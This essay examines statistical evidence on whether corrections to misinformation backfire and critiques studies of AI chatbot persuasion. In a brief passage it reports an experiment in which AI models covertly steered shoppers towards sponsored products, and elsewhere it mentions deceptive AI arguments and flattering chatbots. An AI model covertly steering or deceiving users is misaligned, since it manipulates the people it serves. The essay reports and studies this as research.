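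Prike and colleagues did find some evidence of backfire in a third experiment, with another 276 people, when they used denials that readers distrusted. In one story, a city spokesperson said that a budget deficit had nothing to do with the cost of a new stadium. People who read the distrusted denials blamed the denied cause more often in their written answers than people who had not read them. One participant reasoned that since the city said the arena was not responsible, "it is probably due to the sports arena". But ratings from the same participants showed no backfire. Written answers may exaggerate the effect, because people who have read nothing about a stadium will hardly ever mention one, so a denial can raise the score but hardly lower it.

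Even if this backfire is real, it may be perfectly reasonable. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 30% chance that the stadium caused the deficit. She also thinks that the city would issue a denial with 60% probability if the stadium were to blame, and with only 30% probability if it were not, since nobody would then be asking. By Bayes' rule, the denial should raise her estimate to

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.46, or 46%.

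She has changed her mind in response to evidence about the city's motives, without defending any identity or confusing familiarity with truth. A fact-checker would therefore do better to find a source that the audience does not suspect of a cover-up.

### Reports of backfire that survive

A study that its researchers describe in Nieman Lab also found that the source of a correction matters. After a correction, people's beliefs moved towards the truth about half the time and stayed the same about a quarter of the time. In the remaining quarter, people believed the false claim more strongly. This last outcome was 93% more likely when a politician from the opposing side made the correction, and somewhat more likely among conservatives.

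Some people's ratings rise by chance, so the quarter whose ratings rose points to backfire only if it exceeds the share in an uncorrected group. The gap between friendly and hostile sources is harder to dismiss, since random inconsistency should affect both. But the gap could appear without any backfire if people find rival politicians less convincing, because a weak correction lowers ratings only a little and chance will more often leave them above where they started.

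Other surviving reports of backfire concern outcomes besides belief in a corrected claim. Guess and Coppock cite a 2016 study by Zhou in which some ways of presenting climate change produced a "boomerang" in Republicans' responses. Persuasive messages of that kind may well fail differently from factual corrections. A reader of Mind Hacks made a related objection to Wood and Porter's work, that backfire might persist for convictions that are central to someone's identity and that no statistic could settle. The experiments on gun control and the death penalty partly answer this objection, but they do not cover convictions such as religious belief or loyalty to a political movement.

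The remaining case for backfire is therefore narrow. It might occur in a minority whose reactions are hidden in the average, among people who distrust the source, or on subjects that researchers have not yet tested. As of February 2026, The Logic of Science described the evidence as inconsistent even for the groups and topics in which researchers had first reported the effect. These findings do not support withholding an ordinary correction from a general audience for fear of strengthening the myth.

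### Why false beliefs last

If corrections usually work, something else must explain why false beliefs survive. Nyhan's explanation starts with the modest size of the benefit. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, show that corrections have moderate effects on average and smaller ones in real-world politics. Even these figures may be too high, because successful experiments are more likely to be published.

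The benefit then fades, although researchers disagree about how fast. Porter and Wood tested corrections in three countries and still detected 40% of the effect two weeks later. With Yamil Velez, they found that 39% remained for corrections about COVID-19 in ten countries. But Carey and colleagues found that the effect of COVID-19 corrections did not last in the United States or Britain. Coppock and colleagues point out that Carey's team tested fewer claims.

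Fewer than half of the Americans who visited an untrustworthy website in the weeks before the 2016 election also visited a major fact-checking site. People with the most conservative news diets got about a fifth of what they read from untrustworthy sites. Even popular fact-checks reach a small part of the electorate. More than 150 million people voted in 2020, while the PolitiFact articles in the 2020 experiments averaged about 139,000 views over eight weeks when they corrected claims that suited Republicans, and 45,000 when the claims suited Democrats.

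Politicians can repeat a claim to their supporters for years. In 2009 Sarah Palin popularised the false claim that Barack Obama's health reform would create "death panels". News organisations debunked it in its first year. The bill contained a provision for Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to pay for voluntary conversations with doctors about end-of-life care. The idea had previously attracted support from both parties, but Congress dropped the provision. The government later introduced the payments by regulation, withdrew them in 2011 for fear of more controversy, and did not reintroduce them until 2015.

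Nyhan also considers whether people really hold the false beliefs they report, since some may give the answer that favors their party. Paying participants for correct answers narrows the gap between the parties' answers, but only modestly on the best-known disputes, so he concludes that most of these beliefs are sincere.

Nyhan's account fits the replications better than backfire does, because it allows a correction to work in an experiment and still leave public opinion unchanged. But the account as a whole is less well tested. The evidence for fading, limited reach and political leadership comes from separate studies, none of which measures how much each factor contributes to the survival of a particular belief. Nyhan admits that such questions are hard to answer directly.

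He nonetheless concludes that fact-checkers should put more pressure on the people who spread false claims. In one field experiment, researchers reminded state legislators that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Those legislators were then less likely to make statements that fact-checkers examined or that others publicly questioned. Trump's retreat from the claim that Obama was born abroad provides similar evidence. The release of Obama's birth certificate in 2011 changed opinion only briefly, but belief in the claim seems to have fallen again when Trump disavowed it in the autumn of 2016.

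## Small samples and subgroup findings

If corrections rarely backfire, something else probably produced the backfires of 2005 and 2006, and small samples are one likely cause. The first weapons result came from 33 conservatives, while the later experiments that found no backfire had thousands of participants.

A small study can miss a real effect. When a small, noisy study does find a statistically significant effect, its estimate is likely to be far too large and may be in the wrong direction, as Gelman and Carlin (2014) showed in *Beyond Power Calculations*.

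Gelman and Carlin's calculation starts with the standard error, which describes how far a study's estimate typically falls from the true effect by chance. A statistically significant estimate lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They assume a true effect and calculate what would happen if the study were repeated many times. Power is the share of repetitions that give a significant result. The wrong-sign rate is the share of those significant results that point in the opposite direction to the true effect. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant results, whatever their direction, divided by the size of the true effect.

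### What 33 conservatives can show

In Nyhan and Reifler's first weapons experiment, 32% of uncorrected conservatives and 64% of corrected ones agreed with the false claim. If those percentages represent 6 of 19 and 9 of 14 people, the difference has a standard error of 16.7 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly 0 to 65. If they represent 7 of 22 and 7 of 11, the standard error is 17.6 points and the interval runs from −3 to 66. In either case, the correction could have had no effect or tripled agreement.

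The regression used answers from all 130 students, but the liberals' answers, which helped determine its slope, can't show how conservatives react to a correction.

An even split of 16 and 17 would have given a standard error of 16.5 points, about the lowest possible with 33 people. Only a difference of at least 32 points could then have been significant. Suppose the correction raises agreement by 5 points. The estimate would reach +32 in 4.9% of repetitions and −32 in 1.2%, so the study's power is about 6%. Roughly one significant result in five would have the wrong sign, suggesting that the correction worked. The significant results would average 39 points in size, almost eight times the true effect, and even the smallest would be more than six times the true effect.

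The table repeats the calculation for larger true effects.

| True rise in agreement | Power | Significant results with the wrong sign | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6% | 19% | 7.8 |
| 10 points | 9% | 6% | 4.0 |
| 20 points | 23% | 0.3% | 2.1 |
| 32 points | 49% | almost none | 1.4 |

Public health researchers usually plan for 80% power. With 33 conservatives, the study would reach that standard only if the correction raised agreement by at least 46 points. Detecting a 5-point rise with the same power would take about 1,400 conservatives in each group.

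Gelman and Carlin argue that the assumed effect should come from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may be exaggerated. Here, that evidence comes from the large replications, in which corrections usually lowered belief. If the true effect were a fall of 5 points, about one in 85 repetitions of the study would still produce a statistically significant backfire of more than 32 points.

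The small sample probably doesn't explain all of the 2010 article's results. The correction's effect varied significantly with ideology in three of the five experiments, once in the opposite direction, and chance alone would rarely produce that many significant differences. The wording of the articles and questions may have contributed.

A large sample doesn't help if the effect is tiny. Gelman and Carlin discuss a 2007 study of 2,972 Americans, in which 56% of the most attractive parents had a girl first, compared with 48% of other parents. The difference was significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But research on births suggests any true difference is well under 1 point. Even a true difference of 1 point would have the same ratio of effect to standard error as a 5-point effect among the 33 conservatives, and therefore the same power, wrong-sign rate and exaggeration.

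Some methodologists criticize these measures. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, argues that the wrong-sign rate adds nothing to ordinary error rates, and that the smallest estimate that would be significant in a study is a better way to teach people about exaggeration. Gelman replied that the measures help explain what goes wrong when researchers select results for their significance. The disagreement hardly matters for the 33 conservatives, because the smallest significant estimate is 32 points whatever the true effect. An effect that large would mean that one paragraph in a news article doubled agreement with the claim it contradicts, which is hard to believe.

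### The group that backfires keeps changing

Researchers who make enough comparisons will probably find an unlikely result by chance, and dividing participants into subgroups is an easy way to add comparisons. The 2020 review by Swire-Thompson and colleagues lists the groups in which researchers had reported worldview backfire.

| Year | Subject of the correction | Group that reportedly backfired |
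|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Iraqi weapons | Conservatives |
| 2012 | Climate change | Republicans |
| 2013 | "Death panels" | Sarah Palin's supporters who knew a lot about politics |
| 2014 | Vaccines | People with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines |
| 2015 | Flu vaccine | People very concerned about side effects |
| 2016 | Climate change | Republicans with a strong interest in politics |
| 2019 | A fictitious story about politicians misusing public funds | Right-wing participants who paid attention |

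The extra condition changes from study to study, from knowledge to worry to interest to attention, and the theory did not predict which would matter. This weakens the possible defence that all these people had some reason to resist the correction. In the vaccine experiment by Horne and colleagues, the pattern reversed. People with the least favourable attitudes to vaccines were the most receptive, while those with the most favourable attitudes became slightly less favourable, which Horne's team attributed to regression to the mean.

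Suppose a correction has no effect on anyone, and a researcher has recorded whether each participant is on the left, in the centre or on the right, whether they know much about politics, and whether they care about the issue. This gives 7 groups defined by one answer, 16 defined by two and 12 defined by three, or 35 in all. Each group has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant backfire by chance alone. If the 35 tests were independent, the probability of at least one such result would be 1 − 0.975³⁵, or 59%. The groups share members, so the real figure is lower, but still far above 2.5%.

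This can happen even if a researcher doesn't run all 35 tests. A researcher who looks at the averages, notices something odd among conservatives who care about Iraq, and tests only them has still used the data to choose the group. Nyhan and Reifler chose their group of eight conservatives this way, but they disclosed it, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues cite them as an example of how to label an exploratory analysis.

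Another common mistake is to find a significant effect in one group but not in another, then conclude that the groups differ. The researcher has to test the difference itself, which takes much more data. In the bus-lane experiment with 1,000 readers, the after-only estimate has a standard error of 1.6 points. If half the readers are drivers and half are bus passengers, the standard error is 2.2 points within each group and 3.2 points for the difference between the two effects. Reducing that to 1.6 points would take 4,000 readers.

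Swire-Thompson and colleagues advise researchers to name their subgroups beforehand, ideally in a preregistration. The second experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* is a good example. The researchers repeated the four conditions of the first experiment, which had shown a familiarity backfire, and preregistered the prediction that the backfire would recur after a week but not immediately. It did not recur, and because of the preregistration, they could not present a result from another group or delay as a confirmed prediction.

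Publication bias, the tendency for significant results to be published more often than others, makes these problems worse. If 100 teams each tested a correction on 33 conservatives, and the correction really raised agreement by 5 points, about six teams would get a significant result, and one of those six would probably have the wrong sign. If journals published only these six, readers would see corrections that appeared to change agreement by 30 or 40 points. They might then look for reasons why one team found the opposite effect, even though it arose by chance.

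### Does it help a chatbot to know who you are?

The main estimates of AI persuasion now come from samples large enough to avoid most of these problems. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 British participants, and conversations with the leading models of the time moved their opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. Selecting only statistically significant results would hardly exaggerate averages that large and precise. The problems return when researchers ask whether personal data make a chatbot more persuasive, which people are most susceptible, or how long the change lasts.

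The best-known evidence on persuasion with personal data comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In their study, 900 Americans held short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

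When GPT-4 had the personal data, its odds of increasing participants' agreement with its side were 81% higher than a human opponent's (interval 26% to 161%). Without the data, its odds were 22% higher (interval −16% to 77%). Only the first result is significant, but showing that the personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive requires a direct comparison between its two versions.

The original article reported that GPT-4 with personal data "strongly outperforms" GPT-4 without them, a significant difference (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published an *Author Correction* that fixed a calculation error and changed the p-value to 0.07. Personal data raised the odds by an estimated 49%, but the interval ran from −3% to 128%. Salvi and colleagues attributed this result to limited statistical power and withdrew the claim that the study had shown an advantage from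 personalisation.

Salvi and colleagues divided 600 debates among 12 conditions, which left 150 for each version of GPT-4. The corrected interval implies that personal data would have had to raise the odds by about 53% to give a significant result. If the true increase were 10%, the study's power would be about 7%, hardly higher than with the 33 conservatives. Salvi and colleagues chose a sample similar in size to those of earlier studies instead of calculating the size they needed. They preregistered the experiment, which limits the search for a convenient result but doesn't prevent low power or arithmetic errors.

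On the topics about which people held the strongest opinions, the study estimated the advantage of personalised GPT-4 over humans at 64%, with an interval from −15% to 216%. This non-significant result doesn't show that strong opinions protect people, because the interval includes advantages even larger than the overall 81%.

Salvi and colleagues also describe a "backfire reaction" in every type of debate except those against personalised GPT-4, because participants tended to move towards the side they had argued. Participants had spent ten minutes making the case for their assigned side and may have persuaded themselves, which is different from a correction backfiring. No group skipped the debate, so we can't tell from the experiment what their opponents' arguments contributed.

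Hackenburg and colleagues measured the benefit of personalisation much more precisely. They gave some models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on personal and political information. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to the persuasive effect, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64, and no method added more than 1 point. An experiment needs a standard error of about 0.15 points to have 80% power to detect an effect of 0.43 points. Theirs, with almost 77,000 people, had a standard error of about 0.11 points.

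Smaller studies have given less consistent answers. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, reported that personalised messages from ChatGPT were more influential than generic ones, but they split 1,788 people across seven sub-studies, an average of about 255 each. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in the second study but not the first. The researchers suggest that the writers and recipients were better matched the second time. That may be right, but it needs to be tested in another study, as do Nyhan and Reifler's explanations for why their weapons result reversed.

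The evidence so far suggests that personalisation has a small benefit in a single political conversation. The benefit may be small because even a chatbot with no profile of a person can respond to what that person writes. Personalisation might matter more with richer data or over a longer relationship than these experiments allowed.

The same caution applies to claims about which people are susceptible. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which the effect of deceptive AI arguments depended on people's prior position, knowledge of the topic and involvement in it. Researchers defined the backfire groups by much the same traits, so the finding needs a replication with the groups specified in advance.

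*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) sets a better example in how it compares AI models. Five models tried to steer shoppers towards sponsored products while concealing the attempt. The share of shoppers who chose a sponsored product ranged from 29% to 51% depending on the model. The researchers labelled the comparison exploratory and adjusted for the number of tests, after which no difference between models was significant. All five shares were above the 20% expected by chance, so the finding that AI can steer shoppers does not depend on which model was best.

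### A lasting change in 47 people

It is hard to study whether an effect lasts because participants drop out and the effect usually fades, so researchers have to detect a smaller effect with fewer people.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reported large effects that grew over time. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of eight acts from 1 to 9, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly. After rating each act, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. For four acts, the chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For the other four, it talked about neutral subjects such as cats and dogs. Participants rated each act again after the conversation, and 47 of them did so once more two weeks later.

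When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating among these 47 people fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. When it argued for stricter judgement, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7. The second analysis included only 26 people, because the others had not rated any of the relevant acts below 5. Average ratings hardly changed after the neutral conversations.

The immediate effect may well be real, but the evidence that it strengthened is poor. Ratings did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and the follow-up for either direction of persuasion. When Teng and colleagues combined the two directions into one index and excluded two outliers, the difference from the neutral conversations after two weeks was only just significant (p = 0.043). Data in their supplement suggest that part of the effect shrank. Among acts that people had first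 rated above 5, ratings in the neutral condition fell over the two weeks while ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same, so the gap between them narrowed.

Teng and colleagues planned their sample to detect large effects. With 47 people, the average change has to be at least 0.3 times the standard deviation of the individual changes to be significant, and with 26 people at least 0.4 times. If the true effect is smaller, any significant estimate will exaggerate it. In the much larger experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after a month. Moral judgements might behave differently, but it would take many more than 47 people to show that AI's influence on them grows while its influence on other opinions fades.

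### What pooling the studies can and cannot fix

Combining small studies reduces the noise in their average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was 0.02 SD more persuasive, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. This means that AI persuaded people about as well as other people did, not that it had no effect.

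The individual results varied widely. Hölbling and colleagues estimated that 76% of this variation reflected real differences between the studies and the rest was sampling error. They tested whether the AI model, the topic, or the format (a conversation or a single message) explained the variation, but none had a significant effect when tested one at a time.

When Hölbling and colleagues put all three factors into one regression, it appeared to explain 82% of the variation between studies, but it estimated six coefficients from only 12 results. The disadvantage of single messages grew from 0.05 SD to 0.49 SD, and the older GPT-3 models came out as more persuasive than GPT-4. The researchers warn that the model may be overfitted, meaning that it fits chance patterns in these 12 results and would predict new ones poorly. Searching for subgroups creates much the same problem, but with people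 as the data points instead of studies.

Hölbling and colleagues also looked for publication bias. One test found that smaller studies tended to report a greater advantage for AI (p = 0.018), as they would if journals had rejected small studies with disappointing results. Another method, which estimates how many studies are missing, found none. They conclude that the risk of bias is low, though 12 estimates are too few to settle the question. The most extreme result came from a small study, the GPT-4 debates by Salvi and colleagues, and Hölbling and colleagues attribute it to personalisation. After the correction of September 2026, chance is at least as good an explanation.

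The pooled average of 0.02 SD is also out of date and underestimates how persuasive current systems are. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and some of the AI messages came from GPT-3. In a larger experiment published in 2026, AI was more persuasive than expert humans.

Small samples and subgroup searches barely affect estimates of the average effect of a conversation with AI, but they have made AI look more dangerous by exaggerating how much personal data helps it persuade and how strong the evidence is for lasting change. Small samples can also hide a real danger, because a small study that finds nothing significant rules out very little. Even the corrected result for personalised GPT-4 is compatible with personal data more than doubling the odds of persuasion.

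## Unreliable ratings and regression to the mean

Even a large study relies on ratings that might have been different on another day. Someone with no settled view of the bus lanes could rate the rumour 6 out of 10 on Monday and 3 on Thursday without learning anything in between. If she read the ambulance records on Tuesday, a researcher would probably count the drop as a successful correction, while a rise from 3 to 6 would look like a backfire.

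### How a noisy item creates a false backfire

Test–retest reliability (r) is the correlation between the same people's answers to the same item on two occasions, with no treatment in between. It is 1 if the first answers predict the second perfectly and 0 if they don't predict them at all. Swire-Thompson and colleagues' 2020 review recommends at least 0.70 for a single question. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), an article on psychological measurement, reports reliabilities between 0.76 and 0.84 over eight weeks for the Big Five Inventory-2, a well-established personality questionnaire.

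Low reliability leads to regression to the mean. Some people who answer 0 are certain that the rumour is false. Others would usually say 2 or 3 but happened to choose 0 that day, and next time they will probably give something closer to their usual answer. The average for everyone who first said 0 therefore rises, although nobody has changed their mind. If the mean and spread of all the answers stay the same, the expected change follows a simple formula:

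expected second answer = mean + r × (first answer − mean)

Suppose answers on a scale from 0 to 10 have a mean of 5, and the correlation between people's first and second answers, r, is 0.40. People whose first answer is 0 would then give second answers that average 5 + 0.40 × (0 − 5) = 3.0. If r were 0.85, their second answers would average 0.75.

Now suppose that between the two ratings everyone reads a correction that lowers belief by 2.5 points. On the noisy item, the people who began at 0 end at 0.5, so their belief seems to have risen even though the correction worked. On the reliable item, they stay at the bottom of the scale. Swire-Thompson and colleagues illustrated the problem with simulated data for 30 participants, using the same reliabilities and the same correction.

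| First answer | After the correction, r = 0.40 | After the correction, r = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 6.75 |

People who began at 10 show the opposite error. Their ratings on the noisy item fall by 5.5 points, more than twice the true effect of the correction.

Regression to the mean therefore produces false backfires among people who already reject a claim, whereas the worldview theory predicts real ones among people who believe it. This supports Horne's explanation for the slight decline among people who began with the most favourable attitudes to vaccines.

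Regression to the mean can't explain Nyhan and Reifler's results, because their students rated each claim only once. In an after-only experiment, an unreliable item adds noise to the estimates. If people's real opinions vary equally in both cases, an experiment using an item with a reliability of 0.40 needs about twice as many participants as one using an item with a reliability of 0.85 to achieve the same power. Any unreliability would therefore have made Nyhan and Reifler's already imprecise estimates even less precise.

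### One question or several

Asking several questions about the same belief and averaging the answers reduces noise, because accidental highs and lows partly cancel. If a single question has a reliability of 0.50, the average of three equally reliable questions has a reliability of 0.75.

The published backfires fit this explanation. Swire-Thompson and colleagues reviewed 72 measures from 31 studies and found a backfire on 13 of the 35 single-item measures (37%) and 3 of the 37 multi-item measures (8%). All the familiarity backfires and 70% of the worldview backfires came from single-item measures.

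This is only indirect evidence, because the review compared different studies and few of them had reported reliability. Researchers who analyse questions separately also make more comparisons, so they are more likely to find a backfire by chance. Horne's experiment on vaccine attitudes was an exception, with a five-item scale that had good reliability and was related to whether parents had ever refused a vaccine. Another team later reanalysed the five items separately, arguing that they measured different things. If so, averaging the answers could hide real differences.

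### Twenty-one false claims, three weeks apart

Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. They ran two nearly identical experiments, in which 388 and 532 Americans completed both sessions. Participants rated 21 false claims and 21 true ones from 0 to 10, then rated them all again three weeks later. Some of the false claims were political, such as one about the cause of the gender pay gap. Others were obscure, such as the claim that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mainly made of meat.

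In the correction group, participants learned after each rating whether the claim was true and read a short explanation that cited a reputable source. The control group received no corrections, so its answers showed how reliable each item was and how often belief rises without correction. The researchers randomly assigned people to the groups only in the second experiment. In the first, they recruited the two groups at different times.

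They defined an item's backfire rate as the share of corrected participants whose rating rose by at least 2 points. They ignored 1-point rises because someone undecided between 7 and 8 could easily choose 7 the first time and 8 the next. In the first experiment, ratings rose by this much in 13% of cases after a correction and in 24% of cases without one. The figures in the second were about 14% and 25%. (The article attaches the second pair to the wrong groups, but the same sentence reports that the control group had the higher rate.)

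Belief did not rise significantly more often in the correction group than in the control group on any item. Without the control group, a researcher could have reported that about one in eight corrections backfired. On the worst items, belief rose in about a third of corrected participants.

Backfire rates varied widely across items, and reliability predicted much of the variation. The correlation between an item's reliability and its backfire rate was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second, so the less consistently people answered an item, the more often it seemed to backfire. Some correlation is almost inevitable, because ratings that fluctuate a lot will often rise. But the researchers calculated reliability from the control group and backfire rates from the correction group, so the relationship does not come from random error in the same people's answers.

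The worldview theory explained the backfires less well. Claims that participants considered important, to themselves or to society, were no more likely to backfire. In the second experiment, backfires were more common on claims that participants had initially believed less, as regression to the mean would predict.

Familiarity seemed a more promising explanation, since unfamiliar claims backfired more often, and this relationship was significant in the second experiment. But people also answered unfamiliar claims less consistently, presumably because many were guessing. When Swire-Thompson and colleagues accounted for reliability, familiarity explained no further variation in backfire in the first experiment and only another 7% in the second. With 21 items, they could not clearly separate the effects of familiarity and reliability.

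The control group's average belief rose slightly over the three weeks, probably because participants had seen the claims before. This rise could hide a small familiarity backfire, so the researchers also compared the corrected group's later ratings with the control group's first ones. The corrected group's belief was significantly higher on one item in one experiment, the claim about Marmite, but the difference was no longer significant after they adjusted for the number of comparisons.

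We can't tell from these experiments whether the questions were poor or the participants had no firm beliefs to report. Better wording would help only if the questions were the problem.

### When drift looks like persuasion

In studies of AI persuasion, regression to the mean can make a chatbot look more effective than it is. Suppose a researcher recruits people who rate a belief at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, where the mean rating is 50 and the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.7. Their expected second rating is 50 + 0.7 × 30 = 71, even if nobody argues with them. If they average 62 after talking to a chatbot, a before-and-after comparison shows a fall of 18 points, but the chatbot caused only 9 of those points.

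People who start at 20 shift the other way, to an expected second rating of 29. A chatbot that always argues against a person's first answer will therefore seem to persuade both groups, because each group's average rating would have moved in the direction the chatbot argued even without the conversation.

A randomised control conversation solves this problem because both groups start with the same expected mix of settled and accidental answers. They should therefore drift by the same amount, and comparing them cancels out the drift. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that researchers treat both changes within the same people and differences between groups as strong evidence of persuasion. But when a study has selected people by their first answers, only the comparison between randomised groups removes the drift.

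Within a single session, the drift may be very small. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with voice conversations, the 164 people in the control group moved by an average of 0.22 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The published figures imply a correlation of 0.94 between their first and second ratings. People may have remembered their first answer, so this correlation does not mean that their opinions would be equally stable over several weeks.

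The conspiracy experiments in *Just the Facts* included only people who rated their belief at 50 or above. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the conspiracy theory and by 1.4 points after one on an unrelated subject, so regression to the mean explains little of the result. The first experiment found a fall of 10.9 points but had no unrelated conversation for comparison. However, belief fell by 3.8 points in a randomly assigned group whose chatbot tried to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments. Regression to the mean probably accounted for no more than that, unless this chatbot strengthened people's belief.

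One reason for the small drift is that participants had just named a theory they found compelling. Their ratings should regress towards the average for such people, which is well above 50. The cut-off at 50 therefore excluded relatively few people (126 in the second experiment, compared with 903 in the final sample).

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it, and varied what people learned about the chatbot beforehand. Among people who received no disclosure, support was 12.6 points higher after the conversation than before, but the study had no control group that was not exposed to the chatbot's arguments. Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain this rise, because the researchers did not select people by their first rating, so upward drift among opponents should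 roughly cancel downward drift among supporters. Other changes between the two ratings could still have contributed. The study's main result is more secure because the researchers assigned the disclosures at random. Revealing the chatbot's instructions and its aim to persuade cut the rise by almost 7 points compared with no disclosure.

The study of moral judgements by Teng and colleagues shows that a control group can fail to remove drift if researchers combine its answers in the wrong way. Their chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but for the neutral conversations the researchers averaged high and low ratings together. Upward and downward drift could then cancel, making the control ratings look stable. The fall in the control group's high ratings over the two weeks appeared only in the supplement, where the researchers separated high ratings from low ones.

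Their combined persuasion index has the same problem. It divides the change in rating by the first rating. For persuasive conversations, it counts any change in the chatbot's direction as positive. For neutral conversations, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative. Suppose the chatbot has no effect, and drift alone turns a 2 into a 3 and an 8 into a 7. The persuasive conversations would score +50% and +12.5%, an average of 31%. The neutral ones would score +50% and −12.5%, an average of 19%. The chatbot would seem to have an effect of about 12 percentage points.

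Teng and colleagues reported averages of 16% and 3% after two weeks. The low neutral score suggests less drift than in this example, so drift may explain only part of the difference. Their evidence for an immediate effect is better, because the effect held up when they compared high ratings with high and low with low. But they did not compare the first ratings with those two weeks later in the same way, so their check for regression can't show how much of the total change came from the chatbot.

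An experiment can test arguments against people's starting views without this problem. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* did this by comparing people with a randomised control group and adjusting for six earlier measures of their opinion.

### How reliable are the AI studies' measures?

Political persuasion studies often use several questions to measure an attitude. The experiment on universal basic income averaged three, and in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with a series of statements. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used three questions and reported a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.90. Alpha measures how well answers to different questions agree on one occasion. It doesn't show whether people would give the same answers next month, because a passing mood could affect all three answers.

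The conspiracy and moral judgement studies use a single rating for each belief or act, so Cronbach's alpha cannot be calculated. Teng and colleagues reported the reliability of their questionnaires about personality and attitudes to AI, but not of the moral ratings their conclusions depend on. Researchers who measure a control group twice could report a test–retest correlation without collecting more data.

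In a randomised comparison, random noise in the ratings widens the confidence interval and makes the effect smaller in SDs, but it does not bias the average effect in points. A conversation that would shift opinion by 0.40 SD on a perfectly reliable scale would shift it by about 0.33 SD on a scale with a reliability of 0.7. Two studies' effects in SDs may therefore differ partly because one questionnaire is more reliable than the other.

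Noise also makes it harder to find out who is most susceptible. *Just the Facts* found no sign that the chatbot worked less well on people who had heard counterarguments before, but it measured that experience with two questions whose alpha was only 0.62, so a real difference could be hard to detect.

When researchers select people with strong views and report only before-and-after changes, regression to the mean makes AI look more dangerous as a persuader and more useful for correcting false beliefs. In studies of belief entrenchment, it can make AI look safer. In the earlier example, if a flattering chatbot strengthened a belief by 5 points, a rating of 80 would still fall to 76, and the person would seem to have become more moderate. The main estimates of AI persuasion largely avoid both errors because they use randomised control groups, although noisy questions may still make the effects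 look somewhat small when measured in standard deviations.

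## Results that depend on the topic or the wording

People can answer a question consistently but understand it differently than the researcher intended. This may have happened with the statement about Iraqi weapons that produced the most famous backfire.

In a 2016 draft based on 8,100 people, Wood and Porter found a backfire on only one of 36 issues, Iraqi weapons. Wood told Poynter that the backfire appeared with a "convoluted survey item" but not with a simpler one. (Poynter's summary mentions a simpler correction, but Wood was clear that he meant the question.) In the abstract of the final version, they report "no corrections capable of triggering backfire". The two accounts are compatible if the backfire came from the question rather than the correction.

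Nyhan and Reifler's 2005 statement, that Iraq had the weapons but Saddam Hussein hid or destroyed them before US forces arrived, shows how this could happen. Suppose 60 of 100 conservatives believe Iraq had the weapons, and 30 of those 60 think US troops found them. Without a correction, only the other 30 should agree with the statement, because troops can't have found weapons that Saddam had successfully hidden or destroyed. A correction then convinces 10 of the 60 that Iraq had no weapons, and the other 50 that troops found none. All 50 can now agree with the statement, so agreement rises from 30 to 50 and a researcher would report a backfire, even though the number who believe Iraq had the weapons has fallen from 60 to 50.

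Nyhan and Reifler didn't ask about the two beliefs separately, so their data can't test this explanation. The explanation does fit the reversal in their second weapons experiment, where they dropped the part of the question about hiding or destroying the weapons. Porter suggested to Poynter that the Iraq War was perhaps uniquely able to provoke backfire. That could explain why only one issue in 36 backfired, but not why a simpler question about the same issue removed the effect. Chance is another possibility, since tests of 36 corrections with no effect would produce about one significant backfire on average. To separate wording from chance, a researcher would have to assign the two versions of the question at random and test the difference between them.

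### Why topics need sampling too

Researchers usually recruit hundreds or thousands of people but use only one or two topics, chosen because they are in the news or easy to write about. If researchers want to draw conclusions about corrections or persuasion in general, their topics are also a sample, and often a very small one.

Suppose the bus-lane rumour is one of hundreds about a city's policies. Corrections lower belief in these rumours by 7 points on average, but the effect varies between rumours with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, corrections backfire on about 8% of the rumours. A researcher who picked one of those could repeat the experiment with 100,000 people and wrongly conclude every time that corrections generally backfire.

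For an experiment that divides N people evenly among K topics and puts half of them in a control group, the standard error of the estimate for the average topic is

SE = √(τ²/K + 4σ²/N)

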